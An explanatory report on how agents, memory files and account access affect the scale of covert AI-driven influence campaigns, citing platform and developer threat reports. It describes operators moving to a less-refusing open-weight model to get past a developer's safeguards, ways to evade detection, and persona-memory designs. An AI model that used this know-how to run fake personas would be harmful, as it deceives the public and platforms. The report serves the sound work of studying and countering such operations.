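# How tool use, memory and account access change the scale of AI-driven influence operations

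## What an influence operation is, and what an AI agent adds

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it or that it is coordinated. Governments, political parties and companies that sell the service to clients all run such operations. Much of the work happens on social media through inauthentic accounts, which misrepresent who runs them. These accounts often post under a persona, an invented identity with its own biography, opinions and style. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this by hand. Language models can now write the posts, and a model connected to other software can also do related tasks such as keeping records, publishing posts and reading replies. How much larger a campaign can grow depends on what the operator has connected to the model.

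### Telling influence operations from their neighbours

Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, defines influence operations as efforts to influence public debate or decision-making that rely at least partly on covert activity. He reserves "disinformation" for the deliberate spreading of false information. Influence operations often involve disinformation, but they don't have to. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and released them through an invented "hacktivist". The emails were genuine, but the false persona disguised who was releasing them.

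Open advocacy lacks that deception. A residents' group that fills a council's Facebook page with one-sided posts under its own name is campaigning. Advertising is paid persuasion by a buyer who is normally willing to be known, and it stops being ordinary advertising when the buyer lies about who they are. Under Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* standard, advertisers may not use inauthentic accounts to deceive people about the origin, popularity or purpose of an ad. Spammers and fraudsters also hide who they are, but they want clicks or money rather than influence over public opinion.

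In practice, influence operations and fraud overlap because their early steps are the same. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, point out that an election-interference crew and a seller of fake Ray-Bans both have to get online, acquire accounts and disguise them. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta's investigators classified the case as fraud and believed that the makers were storing the accounts for later use, but a dormant account gives little indication of whether it will be used for fraud or for an influence operation.

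Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls the campaigns it removes "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy for users limits the term to sophisticated networks in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The definition doesn't depend on whether the posts are true, offensive or foreign. An earlier wording also required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has since dropped that condition, so the category is now somewhat wider than influence operations.

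A platform that judges behaviour does not have to rule on every disputed claim, and it can act even when the content is unobjectionable. One Russian network that Meta removed had promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian presidential representative. The test also works on hired operators with no fixed politics. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traces about 70 fabricated news sites to a French advertising agency. A rule about ideology would have missed the agency, because it had the same story rewritten in opposite political directions for different audiences. The test still applies when a machine writes the posts, since better prose does not change who controls the accounts.

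A definition based on deception about identity leaves out real people who coordinate under their own names, whatever harm they do. In September 2021 Facebook added a separate policy against "coordinated social harm" and used it to shut down large parts of the German Querdenken network, which had encouraged resistance to pandemic restrictions, according to The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021).

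### The stages of a campaign

Analysts divide campaigns into stages to find places to interrupt them. DISARM, a widely used scheme, is an open catalogue of manipulators' techniques and defenders' responses. Volunteers launched it in 2019 under another name, and DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* lists the European Union, the United Nations and NATO among the institutions that have used it. According to *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025), it groups techniques into four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. Nimmo and Hutchins use ten narrower stages, called links, from acquiring assets to surviving a takedown. They leave out strategic goals because investigators cannot observe them. They do not expect every operation to pass through every link, but breaking one can still disrupt at least part of an operation.

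A division into eight stages makes it easier to see which jobs a machine could take over.

1. Planning: someone settles the aim, the audience and the message.
2. Obtaining accounts: the operation creates, buys or takes over the accounts it will use.
3. Building personas: each account gets a name, a face, a history and views.
4. Writing: someone produces posts, comments and articles.
5. Publishing: the right text goes out from the right account at a sensible hour.
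6. Replying: the personas answer people who respond to them.
7. Measuring: the operators count views, replies and shares. What they need to know is how much of this is authentic engagement, meaning activity by real people outside the operation.
8. Adjusting: they drop what failed and do more of what worked.

Orchestration runs through all of these. It means deciding which account does what and when, as distinct from writing what the account says.

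### A campaign staffed by people

The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company funded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Kremlin catering contracts, shows how much labour the eight stages take. US prosecutors allege in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018) that the company employed hundreds of people. It had graphics, data analysis, search-engine, IT and finance departments. The unit that focused on the United States, known as the "translator project", had more than eighty staff by July 2016. They worked day and night shifts to match American time zones, and managers handed out lists of American holidays so that the personas would post accordingly.

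The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, drawing largely on press interviews with former employees, describes a workplace where, in 2015, about 400 people worked twelve-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms. Each morning the staff received "technical tasks", which set out the day's themes and the conclusions their comments should reach. One former employee, Ludmila Savchuk, had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts each shift. The non-political posts, about cakes or favourite songs, made the personas believable. Managers fined people who missed their quotas or copied old posts, and they watched page views and clicks obsessively.

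Writers earned roughly $700 to $1,000 a month. According to the indictment, the agency's monthly budget exceeded 73 million roubles, or $1.25 million, by September 2016. That money paid for all of Project Lakhta, which also targeted Russians and other foreign audiences, so only part of it went to interference in the American election. The Department of Justice later put the project's proposed budget at more than $35 million from January 2016 to June 2018, again with only a portion directed at the United States. Four hundred people on writers' wages would have cost $280,000 to $400,000 a month, a third or less of the September 2016 budget. The fraction is rough because the staff figure is a year older than the budget, but it suggests that paying people to write was only one of several large expenses.

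In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) use the agency as their main example of an operation run by people. In their view, it was limited by its cost, its pace and how quickly it could learn from results and try again. They expect AI to ease all three limits.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. In a plain chatbot, a person has to act on the answer. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses actions, carries them out through software and reacts to the results.

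In each turn of the loop, an ordinary program gives the model a goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools. A tool is any software function the model can call, such as a search, a web browser, a scheduler or a posting interface. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details that tool needs, for example, a search and the words to search for. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the record, which the model uses to choose the next step. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. The model can act only through this program, so the list of tools determines what it can do.

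Many tools work through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that lets one program send requests to another without anyone clicking through a web page. Meta found a commercial operation in Israel that had built one AI company's API into its system and used it to post comments automatically from clusters of inauthentic accounts.

To post anything, the software also needs account access, the ability to act as a given social media account. A password, a session (the logged-in state that a browser keeps) or an access token can provide it. An access token is a string of characters that a service issues to a program once the account holder has agreed, and the program presents it in place of the password. A token might let a program read messages but not post, and the service can cancel it later. Each right to do something with the account is a permission. An agent's permissions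 might include reading messages, posting, and posting without a person's approval, and an operator can grant the first of these without the last.

A model on its own carries nothing over from one session to the next. Persistent memory is information stored outside the model and loaded again in later sessions. It can be as simple as a text file, and Anthropic found operators who kept their standing instructions in such files and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. A data feed brings in new material, such as news, trending topics or the engagement figures for yesterday's posts.

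An agent's model may be hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so every request passes through a company that can inspect it, refuse it or close the customer's account. Anthropic could write its threat report only because the operators had used a hosted model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, and the developer cannot see or stop what they do with it. Social media companies can still watch what the accounts do, whichever model wrote the posts.

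Autonomy, finally, is the share of a campaign's decisions that no person made or approved. An agent that drafts a hundred posts and waits for a person to approve each one has little autonomy, even though it did most of the work.

### One operator, fifty personas

Suppose a single operator wants to defeat a candidate for mayor in a mid-sized town, using fifty invented residents over the six weeks before the vote. The case and its numbers are hypothetical.

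A text-only chatbot helps the operator plan quickly and write fifty biographies in a morning, but it does not help obtain the accounts. Two posts a day for each persona makes a hundred posts, which the model can write in minutes. The operator then has to publish them, and at two minutes to open the right account, paste the text and check it, that takes over three hours a day. When residents reply, the operator has to notice, copy the exchange into the chatbot and remind it, for example, that the persona is a retired nurse who said last week that she does not drive. To measure results, the operator has to check all fifty accounts and record the figures in a spreadsheet. The chatbot saves the operator from writing but leaves so much clerical work that the operator would probably let most of the personas go quiet by the second week.

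Connecting the same model to memory, tools, accounts and data reduces the operator's clerical work. A stored file holds the nurse's history. The agent reads the overnight replies and the local news, drafts answers in her voice, sends them through a posting tool and records what it said. It compares the week's figures and proposes dropping the complaints about parking, which nobody shared, and keeping the ones about the swimming pool. If the operator still approves each draft, checking a hundred at ten seconds each takes about seventeen minutes. Without that step, the campaign could run unattended for days and its mistakes could go unnoticed, such as complaining that the pool is closed after it has reopened.

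Some parts of an influence operation stay as hard with an AI agent as without one. The agent still needs accounts, and the platform may remove them. Fifty accounts under one controller can share habits that expose the network. The agent also does not bring an audience, and many researchers regard reaching real people, rather than writing for them, as the main constraint.

The connected version also goes somewhat beyond what has been documented. Meta identified generative AI in every covert network it described in August 2026, but reported that it had "not yet seen" the threat actors it tracks use agentic systems extensively at scale. Schroeder and colleagues describe a possibility even further from the documented record, a malicious AI swarm in which many agents coordinate among themselves with minimal human oversight.

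### Measuring spread: the Breakout Scale

If the mayoral campaign went ahead, counting its posts would show only how active it was, and counting likes would mix residents' likes with those from its own accounts. Nimmo proposed the Breakout Scale to address this problem. An investigator identifies the insertion point, the community where the operators first planted their content, and then looks for breakout moments, when people outside the operation carry the content somewhere new. The investigator uses these findings to place the operation in one of six categories.

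| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond the insertion point | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within a couple of hours |
| Two | Either new communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread on any of them | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese-government network on three platforms whose reactions came from its own accounts |
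| Three | New communities on several platforms, but not yet the mainstream media | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories before the press reported on them |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | The *Los Angeles Times* embedding tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts in 2017 |
| Five | A celebrity, politician or other prominent figure repeats it | Donald Trump repeating, in a 2016 speech, a claim about Google that the Russian outlet Sputnik had amplified |
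| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The leak of Democratic National Committee emails in 2016, after which the committee's chair resigned |

A category describes an operation at one moment. By Nimmo's account, the Internet Research Agency had little organic spread in 2014, reached the top of the scale in late 2016 and was back near the bottom by 2019. A category also doesn't measure persuasion. In May 2016 the agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told people on one side to bring their guns. That put the operation in Category Six, although fewer than a dozen protesters and about sixty counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. The rating reflects the danger an investigator would have seen beforehand.

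Publishing more does not raise an operation's category either. Anthropic rated the French agency's network Category Two, although it published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It rated a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic Category Four, and that operation had a local radio station broadcasting its material every day.

The scale fits campaigns that need to spread widely. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works poorly for campaigns that rely on building relationships and joining communities, and that AI is likely to make this problem worse. If the fifty invented residents spent their six weeks befriending undecided voters in private messages on one platform, the operation would rate Category One, even if it changed the result of the vote.

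## Why cheap text alone does not make a large campaign

The Breakout Scale measures how far a campaign spreads. The size of the campaign itself is a separate matter, and "scale" can refer to at least six different things:

- Posts: how much the operation publishes.
- Accounts: how many identities it can publish from.
- Duration: how long the operation lasts, and how long each account survives.
- Two-way conversations: how many real people its personas exchange messages with.
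- Speed of adaptation: how soon it changes course after news breaks or a message fails.
- Staff hours per unit of output: how much human work goes into each post or conversation.

A campaign can grow a great deal on one of these and hardly at all on another. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described a network of at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times since early 2024. Linvill and Warren found that every post was a reply to a real user, and that a language model wrote each one to fit the post above it. The political replies mostly backed Republican candidates in American elections. Many others were about sport, probably to make the accounts look ordinary. The network was therefore large in posts and accounts, and it could take up a new subject as soon as a real user raised one. But the accounts never wrote back when somebody answered, so the network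 held no two-way conversations.

The Russian operation Doppelganger lasted for years, but most of its accounts were barely used. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) reports that its accounts on X typically made only one or two posts each. Anthropic found nearly the reverse in one part of an operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators cloned a single activist's Telegram account and used a model to hold live political conversations with his contacts.

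### How much faster the whole job gets

Cheap text saves hours at the writing stage. What that does for the whole campaign depends on how much of the work was writing in the first place. Suppose writing takes a share *f* of all the staff hours, and AI makes it *s* times faster. The other work takes as long as before, so the new total is (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of the old one, and the campaign as a whole speeds up by:

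1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. The table applies it to a campaign that needs 100 staff hours a week. The division of hours is invented.

| Job | Hours by hand | Writing 100 times faster | Upkeep and monitoring also 20 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
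| Account upkeep | 30 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Monitoring and replies | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Direction | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 60.4 | 12.9 |
| Overall speed-up | | about 1.7 times | about 7.8 times |

Writing the text a hundred times faster makes the campaign less than twice as fast. A better model would hardly help, because even instant writing would leave 60 hours of other work. The campaign speeds up much more when software also maintains the accounts and reads the replies. The work then takes 12.9 hours, 10 of which are spent directing the campaign. Those 10 hours limit the campaign to ten times its original speed unless the operator also hands over some of the decisions.

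The overall speedup depends on how much of the work is writing. If writing took 80% of the hours, making it a hundred times faster would make the whole campaign 4.8 times faster. Writing probably took about that share of Ludmila Savchuk's shifts at the Internet Research Agency, since she had to produce well over 150 posts and comments in each. For the agency as a whole, the share was probably lower, given how little of its budget seems to have gone to writers' wages.

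The formula also assumes that the other jobs stay the same size. An operator who uses the saved time to publish ten times as much will have more replies to read and probably more accounts to manage, so some of the saving disappears.

### What the early cost estimates covered

Two American studies analyzed the economics of the writing stage in 2023, when operators were only beginning to use language models. Both assumed that a person would check the text before publication.

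*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple rule for when a model saves money. If one draft in five is usable, a reviewer has to read five drafts on average to find one worth posting, so the model saves money if a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. The rule leaves out the cost of running the model, which was tiny compared with wages.

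Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, expressed the same idea in dollars. A human-written post costs the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts written in an hour. A machine-written post costs the reviewer's pay plus the computing bill for one draft, divided by the share of drafts that are usable. Outsiders don't know these figures exactly, so Musser drew them at random from plausible ranges 10,000 times and examined the spread of the results. The ranges for wages ($1.41 to $9.53 an hour) and output (5 to 25 posts an hour) came from press reports and job advertisements for Russian troll farms. Musser assumed that reviewing a post is two to ten times as fast as writing one, a range that roughly matched studies of programmers using AI to write code.

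A human-written post cost 44 cents on average. Using the model saved money once about a quarter of its drafts were usable, though the 95% range ran from 12% to 51%. If three-quarters were usable, an operator would save about $3 million over ten million tweets, roughly two-thirds of the writing costs, with a wide range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. A highly reliable model would save about 70% of writing costs.

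For a government propaganda office, these savings are real but not transformative. Three million dollars would have covered less than two and a half months of the Internet Research Agency's parent project at its September 2016 budget. Ten million is also a lot of tweets. Musser estimates that only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey posted more than that in the covert campaigns that Twitter made public between 2018 and 2021.

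Most of the remaining cost was the reviewer's labour. Musser put the computing bill at about a cent per draft, so a campaign that posted everything unread would have had almost no writing costs. But the labour formula suggests that dropping human approval would not by itself make a campaign large, at least while people still do the rest of the work. In the middle of Musser's range, reviewing is six times as fast as writing. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, writing becomes 4.5 times as fast, and the invented 100-hour campaign runs 1.45 times as fast. Removing the reviewer altogether raises that only to about 1.7. The operator would save about eight and a half hours a week and accept the risk of posting something absurd.

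Musser also asked whether a model's developer could make misuse too expensive by detecting propagandists and closing their accounts. If operators had access only to a hosted model, the developer would need at least a 4% chance of catching each output to drive them back to human writers. Once an open-weight model performed almost as well, operators could switch to it much sooner, and the most a developer could add to the cost of a ten-million-tweet campaign fell to about $740,000. The network on X made a similar switch in June 2024, from an OpenAI model to an open-weight model tuned to refuse fewer requests. Linvill and Warren detected the switch because the accounts sometimes posted fragments of the software's instructions.

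Musser's larger omission, the cost of building and maintaining a network of accounts, was deliberate. The analysis modelled an established propaganda outlet that already had its accounts and was deciding whether to change how it wrote posts. Musser noted that running the network often costs more than producing content. The figures therefore show how much such an outlet could save on writers, but give little indication of how large it could grow.

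### The limit set by accounts

Every post has to come from an account, and an account that posts too often looks automated. Platforms also remove accounts. Together these facts put a ceiling on output:

total posts ≤ accounts × plausible posts per day × days before removal

Suppose an operator has 1,000 accounts, each of which can plausibly post ten times a day. If the platform takes 30 days to remove them, the operation can publish at most 300,000 posts. If removal takes three days, the limit is 30,000. The model could write a million posts in either case, but the operator could not publish most of them. To get back to 300,000, the operator would need 10,000 accounts over the month instead of 1,000, bought at the going price.

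An operation with few accounts can be limited to so few posts that one person could write them all by hand. Bad Grammar, a Russian operation described in OpenAI's 2024 report, appears to have used at least a dozen Telegram accounts to post machine-written comments. If twelve accounts each posted ten times a day, they would publish 120 comments, fewer than Savchuk had to write in a shift.

Networks differ greatly in how long their accounts last. Linvill and Warren found no sign that X had suspended any earlier accounts in the network they studied. The network kept adding accounts at a steady rate, and each had posted about 190 times on average. By contrast, a Chinese operation against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, lost almost 200 accounts to platform takedowns in its first few days in late 2025, according to a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT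 to polish status reports on the operation, which OpenAI drew on in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

Better text can make a slightly larger campaign possible. Investigators have often found networks because their accounts posted identical wording, and Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to remove that clue by writing every post afresh. If they do, accounts may survive longer. But shared wording is only one way to connect accounts, and the models also created new clues. Bad Grammar published its model's refusal messages as comments, much as the network on X published its instructions.

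### Publishing is not the same as being read

Even an operation with many durable accounts may have no audience. Goldstein and colleagues listed four things propagandists need to use a language model successfully: a capable model, reliable access to it, a way to distribute its output, and an audience that the content can influence. Being able to generate text cheaply meets only the first two of these needs.

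Their report grew out of a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and they acknowledged it was speculative. They expected cheaper writing to bring in more propagandists and to favour firms that run campaigns for hire. Testing a message across several platforms would cost less, and personas might chat with people one at a time. They also thought the writing would improve, especially where the operators didn't know their targets' language or culture.

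OpenAI's May 2024 report gave an early check on the forecast. The company had shut down accounts belonging to five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. The predictions about writing held up fairly well. Some operators produced better text than they could have written alone, and others produced large batches of short comments. A commercial firm ran the Israeli operation, as the forecast would suggest. But none of the operations had much success in finding readers. None rose above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, and one of them, Bad Grammar, stayed in Category One.

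OpenAI distinguished between effort and effect, and the campaigns' posts seem to have drawn little genuine engagement. Doppelganger's posts on 9GAG, a meme-sharing site, usually received five to ten upvotes, mostly from its own accounts, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. On X, its posts typically had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which suggests the shares were fake. One of the Israeli firm's YouTube channels had a single video with no views. The only recorded views of some posts by Spamouflage, the Chinese network, came from OpenAI's investigators.

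Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale, wrote the report as an investigator at OpenAI. In Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, he said the operators had new technology but had yet to solve "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". He argued that generating content doesn't get an operation very far unless it can also put that content in front of people credibly. He also warned that operations that fail for years can suddenly break out if nobody is watching for them.

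OpenAI was assessing the harm done with its own product, and it could count only the operations it had caught. It had also interrupted some of them early. The Israeli firm's campaign about the Indian elections lasted less than 24 hours before OpenAI stepped in, so its small audience is weak evidence of how far it could have spread.

A later case separates the effect of text from that of distribution more clearly. In 2026 OpenAI described an operation linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The tweets weren't identical, and six is a small sample, but differences in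 wording are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

A large number of posts can still draw many views in total, even if each draws few. The network on X had fewer than 24 followers per account on average, most of them apparently fake, and by mid-September 2024 it had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one repost or like for every 23 posts. But replies appear under other people's posts, where some of those people's readers see them, and a typical reply got several dozen views. At 30 views each, 130,000 replies would have been seen nearly four million times. Linvill and Warren compared the replies to yard signs, which may make a candidate look popular to people passing by. Likes and reposts can't show whether seeing the replies changed anybody's mind.

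### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In the 2024 cases, operators used models mainly to write, translate and correct text. There were exceptions, such as Bad Grammar, which used a model to fix code for posting automatically on Telegram. By 2026, investigators were finding that operators used AI for much more of their work.

Anthropic described a commercial platform, linked to a technology company in Istanbul, that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia. Its operators used Claude to build dashboards that tracked likes and views. In another case, a single operator whom Anthropic tied to United Arab Emirates officials built and managed about 300 accounts alongside four other lines of work. One person in Bangladesh ran a system that turned batches of invented headlines and stories into videos and queued them for publication with little supervision.

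These operators had automated parts of account upkeep, publishing and measurement, which puts them closer to the table's last column than to the one where only writing gets faster. Anthropic did not report how many hours the work took, so we can't tell how close. Elsewhere, automation had not removed the need for staff. According to the status reports the Chinese user gave ChatGPT, one province had 300 operators, even though teams there had been experimenting with open-weight models. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not confirm all of these claims, but an official reporting on the unit's work had little reason to understate its results.

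The more automated campaigns also drew small audiences. Anthropic placed the Malaysian platform in Category Two, with no evidence that it had reached authentic communities, and found that most of the content across its cases drew little or no authentic engagement. In August 2026 OpenAI reported on a Russian operation that had built a sham research institute, with misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty". The operation appeared to have reached relatively small audiences. The widest authentic reach in Anthropic's cases came through state radio and television, which already had audiences.

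## How persistent memory keeps personas consistent

An account that replies once to a stranger and never writes back needs almost no memory. The 686 accounts that Linvill and Warren studied on X worked this way, and the model needed little more than the post it was replying to. Memory starts to matter when a persona has to last, because followers can scroll back through its old posts and people who have exchanged messages with it may remember what it told them. Memory therefore mainly helps a campaign last longer and hold two-way conversations, and does much less to increase the number of posts.

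### What an operation can store

The hypothetical campaign against a mayoral candidate, with its fifty invented residents, could use five kinds of stored information.

| What the operation stores | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Biography and style | The persona is a retired nurse who does not drive and writes short, dry sentences | Her age, job or tone changes from post to post |
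| Past posts | She complained last Tuesday that the swimming pool had closed | She praises the pool's long opening hours |
| History with particular people | A neighbour offered her a lift to the council meeting | She greets him as a stranger |
| Standing instructions | No persona may mention the candidate's family | The operator has to explain the campaign again in every session |
| What worked before | Posts about the pool drew replies and posts about parking did not | The campaign keeps complaining about parking |

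Each persona has its own biography, past posts and personal history, but all fifty can share a single copy of the campaign's standing instructions and past results.

A model carries nothing over between sessions, so it has only the text that the software sends. Suppose a resident asks the nurse whether she will drive to the meeting, and that text leaves out her earlier remark about not driving. The model will make up a plausible answer, which is yes because most retired nurses drive, and this contradicts what the persona said before.

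Stored notes prevent this. After each exchange, a program saves a note outside the model. When a new message arrives, the program selects the relevant notes and adds them to the prompt with the message. It has to be selective because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. The model writes a reply that fits the notes, and the program saves that reply too. The character's biography is usually included without this selection step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a short file with the character's name, age, traits and lifestyle goes into every prompt.

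### The village where the design began

That arrangement comes from a simulated village. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled a small game world with 25 characters, each played by a model then used in ChatGPT and each starting from a one-paragraph biography. A program kept a time-stamped log of what each character saw and did. The log soon grew too long to load whole, so the program scored every entry and loaded the highest-scoring ones:

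score = recency + importance + relevance

The recency score shrinks by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved the entry. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the program first saves the entry. For relevance, a model converts the entry and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the program calculates how similar the lists are. The program then rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them.

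If the neighbour asks the nurse how she is getting to the meeting, her week-old remark that she does not drive might score 0.4 for recency, 0.3 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 1.6. This morning's post about the weather might score 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, a total of 1.2. The older remark ranks higher, so she does not offer to drive him.

The log also held conclusions and plans. Two or three times a game day, the model drew general conclusions, called reflections, from recent entries. With these reflections, a student named Klaus chose to spend an hour with a woman who shared his interest in research, rather than the dorm neighbour he chose without them, whom he saw most often but only ever in passing. Plans stopped characters from repeating themselves. When the model had only Klaus's background and the time of day, it had him eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and again at one.

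After two game days, the researchers interviewed the characters and asked 100 people to rank answers from different versions of the system by how believable they were. They then converted the rankings into chess-style ratings. The full system scored 29.89, compared with 26.88 without reflections and 25.64 without reflections or plans. Without any access to the log, it scored 21.21, slightly below the 22.95 scored by crowdworkers who wrote answers in character. One character denied knowing an acquaintance when she had no access to the log, though she could describe the same person warmly when she had it.

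The study shows that notes make a character more believable to people who have watched a replay of its life. The study covers two simulated days among other simulated characters, a much easier setting than six weeks among real residents.

### How long a persona holds

A model may drift from the biography even if every prompt includes it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an open-weight model drifted significantly from its given personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

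A persona can also drift without obviously contradicting itself. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, tested three small open-weight models in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. They scored each line from 0 to 1 on how well it agreed with the persona's written description and, separately, with the persona's earlier lines. Each model played three roles, giving nine pairings of model and role. Agreement with earlier lines was at least 0.9 in seven of the nine, but agreement with the description ranged from 0.51 to 0.96. The personas mostly sounded coherent from line to line even when they had drifted from their descriptions. A third score, for whether a persona's beliefs stayed stable, ranged from 0.75 to 0.89. Further training raised one model's agreement with its description by 21% to 59%, depending on the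 role.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used longer conversations of more than 100 rounds, with seven models and eight fictional characters. The character's description stayed in place throughout, and no conversation filled more than about three-quarters of the model's context window. Even so, the models became worse at keeping to the characters' knowledge and style, and their measured personality traits moved towards those of the same model with no persona. The decline was steeper when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe, than when they asked the character about itself.

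More recent models did better on a shorter test. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the characters in 40 stories. Each character had a detailed file of traits, relationships, private knowledge and goals, plus a record of events that grew as the story went on. The researchers interviewed the characters at five points. Average scores for how well the answers matched the files ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100, and the typical character showed no decline. When the researchers took the files away from one model, its characters drifted further from their descriptions as the story continued.

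These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because the stories ran for a median of 18 rounds and can't show what happens after 100. The newer models and fuller files may also explain some of the difference. For an influence operation, the length of a single conversation may matter less than these tests suggest, because an operator can run many short sessions that each start from the same file.

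Zhang and colleagues also found that a character could keep its identity without acting on it. In about three-quarters of the decisions they examined, the model would have done something that suited the character even without the persona. The persona file demonstrably changed the kind of action taken in fewer than one in five decisions. When the persona and the model's default favored different actions, the default was more often the cautious one. Fifty invented residents running on one model could therefore have different biographies but similar temperaments.

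### A database and a model with no memory feature

Some AI products save and reload notes automatically. An operator without one can still create persistent memory with an ordinary database and a model that starts every session blank. A short program looks up the nurse persona's record, copies her biography and recent posts into the prompt, and saves the reply. A commercial influence network that came to light in 2025 kept structured records for its personas.

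Simple storage can also work well. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, gave a small open-weight model a plain-text log of everything it had read and done, and a tool for searching it by keyword. They tested the model's recall on records of up to 968,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about thirty times what it could take in at once. With the log, the model answered 95% to 97% of the questions correctly, compared with at most 21% for methods that summarised or hid older material. On a separate set of research questions, the log beat a more elaborate system with a notepad and an archive by 7 percentage points. The researchers had trained the model to use each method, but the log also had the best average accuracy before training.

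A small campaign might not need the search. A persona that posts twice a day for six weeks produces 84 posts. At 40 words each, that is about 3,400 words, which a program can paste into every prompt. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test about building projects, gives some idea of how well this works. An agent that could see all the user's earlier messages found and used the right facts 95.1% of the time, while systems that wrote and retrieved notes did substantially worse.

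The exact scores deserve caution. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) reports that published results for a single memory system can range from 58% to 92%, depending on who tested it and how. But the gap between 21% and 95% is too large for the choice of test alone to explain, since Yang and colleagues ran both methods on the same questions.

A product's built-in memory is mostly a convenience for an operator who can program, because they would still have the capability if the feature were removed. The feature adds more risk when operators can't program or when several work together, because one person can write the persona rules and everyone else can load them. It may also help defenders, since a company that hosts the memory files may be able to inspect them. If the operator keeps a private database instead, even the developer of a hosted model sees only what the operator's program loads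 into each prompt.

### Memory files in real operations

Anthropic found in its September 2026 threat report that influence operations increasingly rely on persistent memory files rather than individual prompts. The best-documented use of these files is to store standing instructions. Operators reused files of political doctrine across hundreds of sessions and also kept lists of banned words and approved sources. One operator was building a course to teach the workflow.

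The operator whom Anthropic tied to United Arab Emirates officials had a master file that set the same mission in every session: to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The operator therefore did not have to explain the campaign's purpose each time.

Shared files can also coordinate people who have never met. Suppose three freelancers open separate workspaces that load the same instructions, with the same claims, sources and forbidden words, and each asks for ten posts about the swimming pool. The thirty posts will push one message in much the same vocabulary, even if the freelancers don't know the others exist. Managers at the Internet Research Agency coordinated content by handing out themes and conclusions every morning. In the cases Anthropic investigated, the central setup provided that coordination, so the people producing the content didn't need to coordinate with one another.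 Investigators who look for contact between members of such a network may therefore find none.

There is stronger evidence that influence operations use memory files than that this use is growing. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and memory files are clearly central in only two of the nine influence operations it described. Outsiders can't tell from this evidence how common the files are or how fast their use is growing.

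The cases also provide much better evidence of reused instructions than of fake personas that last for months. Schroeder and colleagues treat persistent identity and memory as the first defining feature of a malicious swarm. Their expectation that such agents will settle into communities and gradually change how people there talk is still a projection.

### The impersonated activist

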